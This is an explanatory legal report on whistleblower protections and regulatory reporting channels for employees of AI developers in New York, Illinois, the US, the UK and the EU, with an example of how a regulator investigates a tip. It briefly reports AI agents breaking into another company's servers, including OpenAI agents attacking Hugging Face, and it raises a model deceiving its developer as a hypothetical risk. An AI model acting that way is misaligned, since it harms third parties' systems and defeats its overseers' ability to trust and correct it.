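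An employee who knows that a developer left New Yorkers' account details exposed could point to the SHIELD Act. The hacking law most clearly fits a report that an AI agent broke into another company's servers, but it targets intentional access, and the developer would argue that it never intended what the agent did. Skipping a safety test breaks neither law, though it might support a claim of deception if the company had told customers that it ran the test.

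On 17 November, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the state's AI laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will be part of the office's Economic Justice Division and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office. The Legal 500 believes it is the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI. The office was still looking for attorneys to staff the unit in late November, so the first people to answer the September call wrote in before the team was in place.

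### What the RAISE Act adds in January

The unit's main task will be to enforce the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's thresholds for frontier developers and large frontier developers. The Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so it also covers companies based in San Francisco that deploy or operate models there.

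The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes most of the same duties as SB 53, so an employee could report most of the same violations.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that the incident happened. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March and doesn't report it, an employee can report the missed deadline on 5 March in New York, but has to wait until 17 March in California.

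Incident reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, calls the office DIGIT and puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million. The office's first employee is a former general counsel of a compliance company, and the state had not said how many people would join him.

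Members of the public, including employees, can also report incidents to the office. As in California, the office must review developers' reports but is allowed, not required, to review those from the public. It must consider passing reports to the Attorney General. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, whoever sent them. Its reporting provisions don't mention anonymity, and they require a confidential submission system only for developers' summaries of the risks from internal use.

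The final RAISE Act appears to contain no protection for whistleblowers. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, an early version of the bill banned large developers from retaliating against employees who told the company or the Attorney General about a "substantial risk of critical harm". It set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee.

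Legislators seem to have dropped that clause before the first signing. Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, apparently the December 2025 version, has no section on employees, and the official list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has none either. One heading, "Loss of equity", more probably matches the rule in SB 53 that a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage than a protection for employees whose shares a company cancels.

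### What section 740 already protects

Losing the clause may have made little difference to employees, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects whistleblowers in every industry. Under the law, as published by FindLaw, an employee may tell a supervisor or a public body about any practice of the employer that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to involve a violation or threaten more than 50 people, and the employee doesn't have to work on safety.

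The section's definition of an employee includes former employees. It also includes individual contractors who work for the business and are not employers themselves.

In the earlier example of a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, the safety evaluator is the only person California law clearly protects if the developer never promised to run the test it skipped. Section 740 could also protect the payment engineer and a freelance red-teamer if they worked in New York and reported the release there.

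A red-teamer employed by an outside testing firm has weaker protection. Section 740 protects reports about the practices of a person's own employer, and in this example the dangerous release is the developer's decision, not the testing firm's. The tester might have no claim unless a court treated the developer as a joint employer.

New York gives better protection than California to freelancers and to employees outside safety work who know about a danger that breaks no law. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says California leads in protecting AI whistleblowers, but that is hard to accept where these two groups are concerned.

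New York does ask something of employees that California and the EU do not. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The law waives this requirement in five situations:

- the danger to public health or safety is imminent and serious;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
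- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

A tester whose manager ordered the team to skip a test could rely on the last exception. An engineer who discovers an error nobody else has noticed probably has to raise it internally first, unless the danger is imminent. This rule makes an anonymous portal less protective, because a person who complains to a manager and then sends the state the same complaint will be an obvious suspect.

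The rule doesn't apply to people who give information to a public body that is already investigating the practice. Once the Attorney General has opened an investigation, the first reporter's colleagues can answer questions without going to a supervisor.

Section 740's list of public bodies also expressly includes members of Congress, which settles a question that SB 53 leaves open. The list names only American institutions, however, so a New York employee who writes to the AI Office in Brussels probably cannot rely on Section 740.

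An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, attorney's fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. Retaliation includes threats to report a worker's immigration status, which could matter to AI developers' foreign staff. An employer has a defence if it acted for other reasons. Unlike California's law, section 740 doesn't require the employer to prove those reasons by clear and convincing evidence. The court can also make an employee pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

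The statute doesn't specify how closely a job must be connected with New York. An engineer in San Francisco can use the New York portal, but New York law may not protect them. California's section 1102.5 might protect the report if it disclosed a violation of the RAISE Act, but only if a court accepts that the section covers violations of another state's statute.

### Illinois and the other states

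Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says that frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The Attorney General's staff can therefore check their own files if an employee claims that a company hid an incident, whereas staff of California's Attorney General would have to ask OES.

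The law makes the emergency agency responsible for the reporting mechanisms, in consultation with the Attorney General. The synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* doesn't make clear whether employees or the public can use them. It mentions an internal reporting process and whistleblower protections for "covered employees", a term California also uses.

SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations of the new law, according to BillTrack50. Good faith is easier to show than the reasonable cause that California requires. Since 2025, the Whistleblower Act has also protected employees in any industry who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An Illinois engineer outside safety work may therefore be protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law, as in New York.

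Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 315's safety duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Employees can't sue a developer for skipping a test, but they can sue over retaliation under the Whistleblower Act.

States without a law on frontier AI can still investigate developers under their general laws. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of 15 states told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that the coalition, which includes Texas and Florida, also asked the company to preserve its records and protect from retaliation any employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. The letter gives those employees no new legal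 rights, but anyone with evidence about the attack can use it to identify attorneys general who are likely to be interested.

### When a safety failure misleads investors

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* points AI staff to the federal whistleblower programmes run by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in encouraging them, but the SEC's programme is an option for some safety reports.

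Employees of AI developers can report securities fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company may commit fraud if it deceives investors about something that matters to their decision to buy or sell. Suppose a developer tells investors during a funding round that it has completed every test in its safety framework, but its managers know that the team skipped the hardest one. An engineer could report the false statement to the SEC. The developer doesn't have to be listed on a stock exchange, because the ban on fraud also applies when a private company sells shares.

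The engineer would have much less to report if the company had told investors nothing about testing, however dangerous the release. The false statement must also be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A start-up whose whole business is one model might struggle to argue that a failed safety test was unimportant, while the same test might look like a detail at a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. Even if the SEC wins, it can penalise the company for misleading investors but cannot make it run the test or delay the release.

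People can report to the SEC anonymously, but they need a lawyer if they also want to qualify for a share of any penalty. The SEC programme protects them from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC in writing before the employer retaliated. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud internally, but most employees of privately owned developers can't rely on that protection.

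In the best-known complaint to the SEC about an AI developer, whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements discouraged employees from going to regulators. SEC rules forbid such agreements. AIWI reports that five senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in response to the complaint and news about the agreements, but that no direct action on the complaint has become public.

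*Whistleblowers and AI*, by Phillips & Cohen, another firm that represents whistleblowers, also discusses fraud involving public money. If a developer sells a model to a federal agency and lies about safety tests the contract required, an employee can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department then decides whether to take over the case. The law protects both employees and contractors from retaliation. But it requires a false claim for payment, so it wouldn't help with a model the government never bought.

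### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect reports about AI unrelated to investors or public contracts. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties.

As introduced, the bill covers "AI violations", which are breaches of federal law connected with AI or failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers "AI security vulnerabilities", which are security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire emerging AI technology.

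The part about dangers matters most, because few federal laws regulate AI safety. A tester could report the release of the pathogen model without identifying a broken law or estimating the number of likely victims. A security engineer could report badly protected model weights before anyone steals them.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and it isn't limited to frontier developers. They could report to a supervisor, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. Employers could not use a contract to make people give up these rights or take such disputes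 to private arbitration.

The Department of Labor would handle only retaliation complaints. The bill creates no office to receive the original warning, so a tester would still have to choose where to send it, such as the FBI or a congressional committee, and neither would be required to investigate.

Employers can fairly ask what counts as an appropriate response to a danger when no federal law sets a standard, and business groups raised a similar objection to SB 53. But the federal law protecting civil servants has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so courts would have earlier cases to draw on.

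The bill had not become law by August 2026, according to Phillips & Cohen. In late September, its supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring reports that the majorities elected in November promised federal legislation on AI, but The Legal 500 considers new federal laws uncertain.

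### The United Kingdom

Britain's whistleblowing law is part of the Employment Rights Act 1996 and covers almost every industry. It protects workers who reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to anyone's health or safety. A tester in London who reported the pathogen model could rely on the danger alone. The law also covers some contractors who do the work personally, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

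Choosing where to send the report is harder. Workers get the strongest protection if they report to their employer or to a "prescribed person", an authority the government has listed for a particular subject. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office is listed for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for work-related dangers. No authority appears to be listed for AI safety as such. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, doesn't appear to be on the list either.

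A tester who wrote to the Institute would therefore probably have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures, including those to journalists. The tester must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. They must also meet a further condition, such as having already told the employer or reasonably fearing that the employer would retaliate or conceal the evidence. An employment tribunal would then decide whether it was reasonable to tell the Institute. It would probably consider a confidential message to the Institute more reasonable than a newspaper interview, but the tester would learn its decision only after suffering retaliation.

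The government is consulting until 8 January 2027 on changes to whistleblowing law, including whether to make AI-related risks reportable. A new category would help most where a danger to health is difficult to show, such as when a model deceives its developer during ordinary work. But workers would still have no obvious authority to report to unless the government also prescribed one for these risks. The Institute has the expertise, but it depends on developers' cooperation for much of its testing, and they might share less with a body that took complaints from their staff.

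### The authorities side by side

An employee can send the same report to several authorities. Protection depends largely on where the person works, so the last column doesn't apply to everyone who can use the channel.

| Authority | What people can report | Anonymous reports | Who has protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act within its remit | Yes, with a secure inbox | People covered by a member state's law, including contractors |
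| California Attorney General | Violations; dangers from catastrophic risks | No dedicated system; calls are confidential during the initial review | Employees for violations; covered employees also for dangers |
| California OES | Critical safety incidents | Portal is confidential | Employees whose report discloses a violation |
| New York Attorney General | Illegal or dangerous conduct | Yes, at the portal's launch | Employees, former employees and individual contractors, usually after telling a supervisor |
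| New York Department of Financial Services, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | No rule in the Act's reporting provisions | The same people, if they report a violation or a danger |
| Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents; employees' access unclear | Unclear | Employees who report in good faith |
| SEC | Securities violations, including misleading investors about safety | Yes; a lawyer is needed for a reward | Employees who have reported to the SEC in writing |
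| UK prescribed persons | Subjects listed for each authority; apparently none for AI safety | Depends on the authority | Workers, including some contractors |

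## Can an employee hand over confidential information and stay anonymous?

An employee of an AI developer can usually describe confidential matters to an authority, whatever their contract says, and can sometimes hand over documents too. It is much harder to stop the employer from working out who sent the report.

Developers routinely ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them from sharing company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing secret. An equity clawback lets the company take back shares an employee has already earned, so it can punish a breach of either agreement without going to court first.

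### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox described an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

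Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that contained the threat to employees' equity. His signature makes it harder to believe that he hadn't known, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. In some cases, the company had given people only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

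The next day, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee.

Shares in a private company are also worth little to an employee who can't sell them. Five senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics from the share sales it organises for staff. In its reply, the company only repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

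### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, it became public that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The law firm that represented them lists four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC;
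- employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement would have done the most damage to a regulator-run channel, because employees who ask for permission reveal to the company that they are about to report. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI, inspect every contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, and make the company tell past and current employees that they could report to the SEC.

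OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. A spokesperson claimed that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions for "all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). That claim was broader than the company's statement in May, which made an exception for mutual provisions. Voiding these provisions doesn't remove a separate duty to ask for consent before sharing confidential information.

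Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman to ask for the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the SEC had investigated OpenAI. His staff had requested the agreements in July, but the company had not provided them by 1 August.

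The lack of any public action by the SEC does not show that it rejected the complaint, because it normally keeps its investigations confidential.

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) clearly allows staff to report to an outside authority, such as the California Attorney General's hotline, without telling the company first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier AI company, but warns that a company policy doesn't necessarily give employees rights they can enforce in court. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

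### Which laws override these contracts

Four rules limit what a developer can do with a confidentiality agreement, but none of them covers every report.

| Rule | Who can use it | Who may receive the information | What the report must concern | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | The Attorney General, a federal authority, certain people in the company | A violation of SB 53 or a danger from a catastrophic risk | The developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent the report |
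| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | SEC staff | A possible securities violation | Nobody may impede the report, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual, including contractors | US federal, state or local officials, or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law | No liability under US trade-secret law |
| Whistleblower Directive, Article 21 | Anyone who qualifies under the Directive | The company, an authority or, in limited cases, the public | A breach of EU law within the Directive's scope | No liability for sharing information the reporter reasonably believed was necessary to reveal the breach |

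California's section 1102.5 already barred employers from adopting rules or policies that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government. SB 53 added section 1107.1, which explicitly bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making such reports. Other employees have to rely on the older ban, although a court would probably not let a company impose the same restriction by contract.

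SB 53 is less clear about clauses that only require notice or that cancel shares after a report, since neither literally prevents the employee from reporting. An employee could argue that the threat of losing millions of dollars has the same effect, and that cancelling the shares would be retaliation. The law also doesn't specify whether former employees count as covered employees, which matters because exit agreements mainly bind people who have left.

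The SEC's rule avoids the first problem because it forbids any action to "impede" a report. It also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI's whistleblowers complained about a similar clause. But the rule protects only communications about possible securities violations.

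The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 fits most reports to American authorities better. A tester who confidentially tells the California Attorney General that their company broke its safety framework is immune under the Act from trade-secret claims over that disclosure. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from the employee in a trade-secret case under the Act.

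The Act's trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover some of the reports that SB 53 was meant to encourage. Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law. If the company sued over trade secrets in such a report, the employee would have to argue that the lawsuit itself was unlawful retaliation.

The immunity also doesn't mention foreign officials, so the engineer in San Francisco cannot rely on it when writing to the AI Office. That engineer can give the information to an American lawyer, but the immunity might not cover the lawyer if they pass it on to the AI Office. The engineer in Dublin can rely on Article 21 through Irish law.

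### Describing, copying and breaking in

The safest way for employees to report is to describe what they already know. A tester can give the date of the release, the version the team tested and the name of the manager who dropped the test, without taking anything from the company's systems. The company can then base a claim only on the disclosure, and the rules above were written mainly for disclosures.

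Copying a document that the employee is allowed to read is riskier in the United States. Under OpenAI's policy, theft includes "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law". The policy doesn't define when the law protects taking documents, and courts have only partly settled this.

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against an employee who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's data while preparing a fraud case. The court did not decide whether the law protects a whistleblower who takes only what is reasonably necessary. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal court in San Diego refused to dismiss an internal auditor's argument that public policy allowed him to copy bank documents for regulators. An employee who copies the one page that records the cancelled test therefore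 has a much better argument than someone who downloads the whole project folder.

An employee with a good argument for immunity may still be sued. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken documents from an insurance company and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts let the company's trade-secret claim continue because he had not yet proved that he met the conditions for immunity.

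EU law is more generous. According to its preamble, the Directive protects people who copy documents they may lawfully read, or remove them from the employer's premises, even if their contract forbids it. It can also protect someone who reads a colleague's emails or opens files they don't normally use at work. The protection doesn't cover obtaining information through an act that is a crime in its own right, such as hacking or trespass. National criminal law applies to those acts.

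In the United States, whether an employee can lawfully take information depends more on whether they were allowed to access it. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the federal hacking law applies to people who enter off-limits parts of a computer system, not to those who misuse information they were entitled to see. A tester who copies a report from a shared folder has probably not broken that law, but one who borrows a colleague's password to open a restricted folder may have. California's computer-crime statute is broader and can cover taking data without permission. The Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly preserves liability for unlawful access.

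An employee who knows that a restricted file exists can tell the authority what it probably contains and where the company keeps it. The authority may then be able to demand the file.

### Model weights, security flaws and dangerous biology

Some information is dangerous enough that an employee should avoid sending it even to an authority that is entitled to receive it.

A regulator will rarely need a model's weights to establish that a company skipped a test. An employee who copied them would find it hard to defend the copying as necessary, and could cause the harm the law is meant to prevent. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident makes no exception for whistleblowers who remove weights. If the dispute is about which version the team tested, an employee could provide the version's internal name or its hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes.

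Security details need similar care. Someone who reports badly protected model weights can explain which safeguard is missing, when managers learned of it and what the developer had promised in its framework. Instructions for exploiting the flaw add little to the report and would help an attacker who broke into the authority's systems. Ordinary whistleblower laws generally don't permit an employee to send classified government information to an official who lacks the necessary clearance. The Directive doesn't change national rules on classified information.

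In the earlier example of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the strongest evidence may be a transcript that contains the instructions. The tester can instead report how many attempts succeeded, who checked the answers and where the transcripts are stored, and let the authority arrange a safe way to examine them. Sending the transcript abroad could also violate US export controls, which cover some technology for producing dangerous pathogens, so an engineer in San Francisco should get legal advice before uploading it to the AI Office's tool.

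### How a company can identify the reporter

Suppose 60 people at a developer can open the results of a biological-weapons test. According to the access logs, eight of them opened the results in the two weeks before a report to the regulator. Two of those eight also attended the meeting where managers cancelled the follow-up test. If the report describes both the results and the meeting, the company can narrow its suspects to those two people.

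The company may never see the report, but it can learn a lot from the authority's questions unless investigators phrase them broadly enough to hide what they know. Documents reveal more, because a file can record who downloaded it and a company can give each recipient a copy with slightly different wording. Employees who start looking for evidence after they decide to report also create new log entries, which they can avoid by writing down what they already know instead.

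SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify a whistleblower. But it requires a large developer's internal reporting process to allow anonymous reports, so an employee could argue that the developer breaks the law if it traces people who use that process. That argument wouldn't help someone who reported only to the Attorney General.

OpenAI claims it cannot access the metadata that would identify anonymous users of its internal hotline, the Integrity Line. The hotline appears to use the same commercial platform as the AI Office's whistleblower tool, so an employee should check which of the two they have opened. Even if OpenAI cannot access the metadata, the content of a report can still reveal who wrote it.

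The EU has a stricter rule. Under Article 16 of the Directive, the people who receive reports may not reveal the reporter's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone else without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its policy, but AIWI notes that the consent requirement appears only in the EU appendix.

Article 16 doesn't expressly stop a manager from studying access logs to guess who wrote to the AI Office, so the difference from California is smaller than it first appears. The manager would face more legal risk if the purpose was to punish the whistleblower, because the Directive also bans attempted retaliation.

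Financial regulators have shown that an authority can punish attempts to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a senior employee. They relied on a rule that requires bankers to act with due skill, care and diligence. Executives at AI developers have no equivalent rule, so California would probably need to ban such attempts explicitly before it could punish them.

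### What lawyers and support groups can do

A lawyer can send a report without revealing the client's name, remove details that identify the client and check whether a document is worth the risk of copying. The trade-secret immunity also makes a lawyer safer to confide in than a friend or a journalist, provided the purpose is to report a suspected violation. Whistleblowers who report to the SEC anonymously must eventually give it their name to claim a reward, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

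AIWI's Contact Hub refers people to specialist nonprofits and free legal help, and its Defense Grants provide financial support. Through a service called Third Opinion, employees can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. For example, a tester could ask whether a certain kind of result would normally be alarming. A careful answer might help the tester show reasonable cause for a later report, but keeping a record of the exchange could make the tester easier to identify.

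AIWI advises employees to speak to a lawyer before raising a serious concern, even inside the company. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people start inside the company, so that figure doesn't show that internal reports are more dangerous than reports to an authority. Three-quarters of SEC reward recipients had first tried to resolve the problem internally, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. The advice is still sensible, since an internal report may reveal to the employer who is likely to go to a regulator next.

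Groups that support whistleblowers can come under pressure too. One of them, AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about whistleblowing (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

### Do employees know about the channels and trust them?

There is little good evidence on what AI workers think of these channels. AIWI developed a survey with Coventry University for staff at frontier AI companies. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, written before SB 53 became law, reports preliminary results. "Extremely low percentages" of insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on reports, and many respondents did not know their rights or their own companies' internal reporting options. One American insider would not contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency.

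AIWI gave neither the percentages nor the number of respondents, so readers can't tell whether ten people answered or several hundred. Employees also choose whether to take part, and those who already worry about their company may be more likely to answer. According to AIWI, the survey doesn't compare companies, so it can't show whether staff at a developer with a published policy know their rights better than staff elsewhere.

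Employees' behavior points in a similar direction. AIWI (2026) identified sixteen cases in the year to February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, although American law gives them little protection for doing so. Some may not have known that they could go to an authority, or may have doubted that it would act. But AIWI's count would not include confidential reports to regulators, and the AI Office's tool and SB 53's protections were new or did not yet exist for much of that year.

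AIWI has proposed testing whether employees know their options. A company would have to show that 90% of a random sample of its staff could correctly answer 80% of the questions about internal and external reporting. SB 53 doesn't require developers to check whether employees have understood the notices about their rights.

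## How can a supervisor turn a tip into a finding of noncompliance?

A supervisor has to connect the tip to a specific legal duty, then prove the breach with records and testimony it obtains itself. The company could easily attack a case that depended on an anonymous whistleblower's word.

Suppose a large developer promises in its safety framework to repeat its biological-weapons evaluation on the final version of each model before employees start using it internally. Employees start using a new model on 2 March. In April the developer releases it in California and the EU and publishes a report stating that it repeated the evaluation in February. An evaluator tells the supervisor that the team last ran the evaluation in January, on an earlier version.

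### Matching the tip to a duty

The supervisor's staff first triage a tip by deciding whether the authority has jurisdiction and how soon it should act. They would probably give this tip priority because the public is already using the model and the missing evaluation concerns weapons.

Supervisors can make some progress without alerting the company, by comparing the tip with the published report and the version of the framework that applied on 2 March. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that companies had weakened some commitments over time without clear justification. California gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change, so this company might claim that it dropped the promise on 1 March and announced the change at the end of the month. Supervisors could check that claim against a dated record of who approved the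 change.

The AI Office may have another document to compare, because companies that have signed the Code of Practice send it a report on each model with systemic risk. That report may describe the February evaluation differently from the public account.

The next step is to question the evaluator. The Office can do this through its secure inbox, while California's Attorney General can do it only if the caller leaves contact details or rings again. The most useful questions are about records: the internal name of the version the team tested, which system logs evaluation runs, and whether another team or a contractor could have run the test. Investigators should also ask how many people know each fact, so they can later word a demand without exposing the evaluator.

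They can then match each fact to a duty.

| What the evaluator reports | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody repeated the evaluation before staff used the model | Breach of the framework | Unclear, because the duties mainly concern models on the market |
| The company released the model without repeating it | A further breach only if the framework also promised a test before release | Possible breach of the duty to evaluate in Article 55 |
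| The company's published report claims otherwise | Probably a false statement about compliance | Not a listed breach in itself, but finable if the company repeats the claim in reply to an information request |

California has the simpler case because SB 53 makes the company's own promise binding. In the EU, the AI Act's preamble exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The company could therefore argue that it had no duty to evaluate the model until April, so the Office would do better to build its case around the release. If the company has signed the Code, the broken promise also weakens its claim that it complied with the Act by following the Code.

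### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act gives its powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. The Act provides for every step below except the interview.

| Step | When the Office can take it | What the tip adds |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | To assess whether a provider complies | Which records to ask for, and what a truthful answer should contain |
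| Model evaluation | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Which version to test, and which results worried the team |
| Interview | When a person agrees to talk | Who attended the decision and who keeps the records |
| Alert from the scientific panel | When the panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level | Facts for the panel, if the Office can share them safely |

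The Office would normally begin with an information request. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it ask for the documentation a provider must keep and any other information the Office needs to assess compliance. Here it could ask for a list of every dangerous-capability evaluation between January and April, with the version, date and result of each, and any decision not to run one. The company's lawyers may answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

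If the company repeats the claim in its published report, it risks a separate fine for giving false information, but if it corrects the claim, it gives the Office the evidence. The tip also helps the Office notice an evasive answer, such as a statement that the evaluation "covered this family of models", which could be literally true of the January test.

A model evaluation can show whether the released model is dangerous, but it can't prove what a team did in February. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out the detailed rules. The Office can request access to a model's weights and source code, and any other access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider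 switch off logs that would track the Office's work, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, a company that saw investigators go straight to the January version might guess what someone had told them.

The Office has no express power to interview anyone about a general-purpose model. It can ask the company about its internal testing in a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion before it requests access or measures. It can also talk to willing employees, but it cannot summon the manager who approved internal use. Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, the Commission can inspect a company's premises and has an express power to interview people who consent.

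The Office can inspect the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot built by the developer of the underlying model. The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets it order the operator to explain the system and keep relevant documents. Information from such an inspection may be used only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which could include the Act's duties on models. But a company would have good grounds to object if the Office inspected its chatbot just to look for evidence about the model.

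The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the Office to risks from general-purpose models. The Office can act on a tip without an alert, but an alert would strengthen the case for investigating the model's risks directly, without first showing that the company's answers were insufficient. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts, so if it relied on the evaluator's report, the alert would have to avoid identifying the evaluator.

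### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that around ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and around 20 received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). In October she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes the requests as binding.

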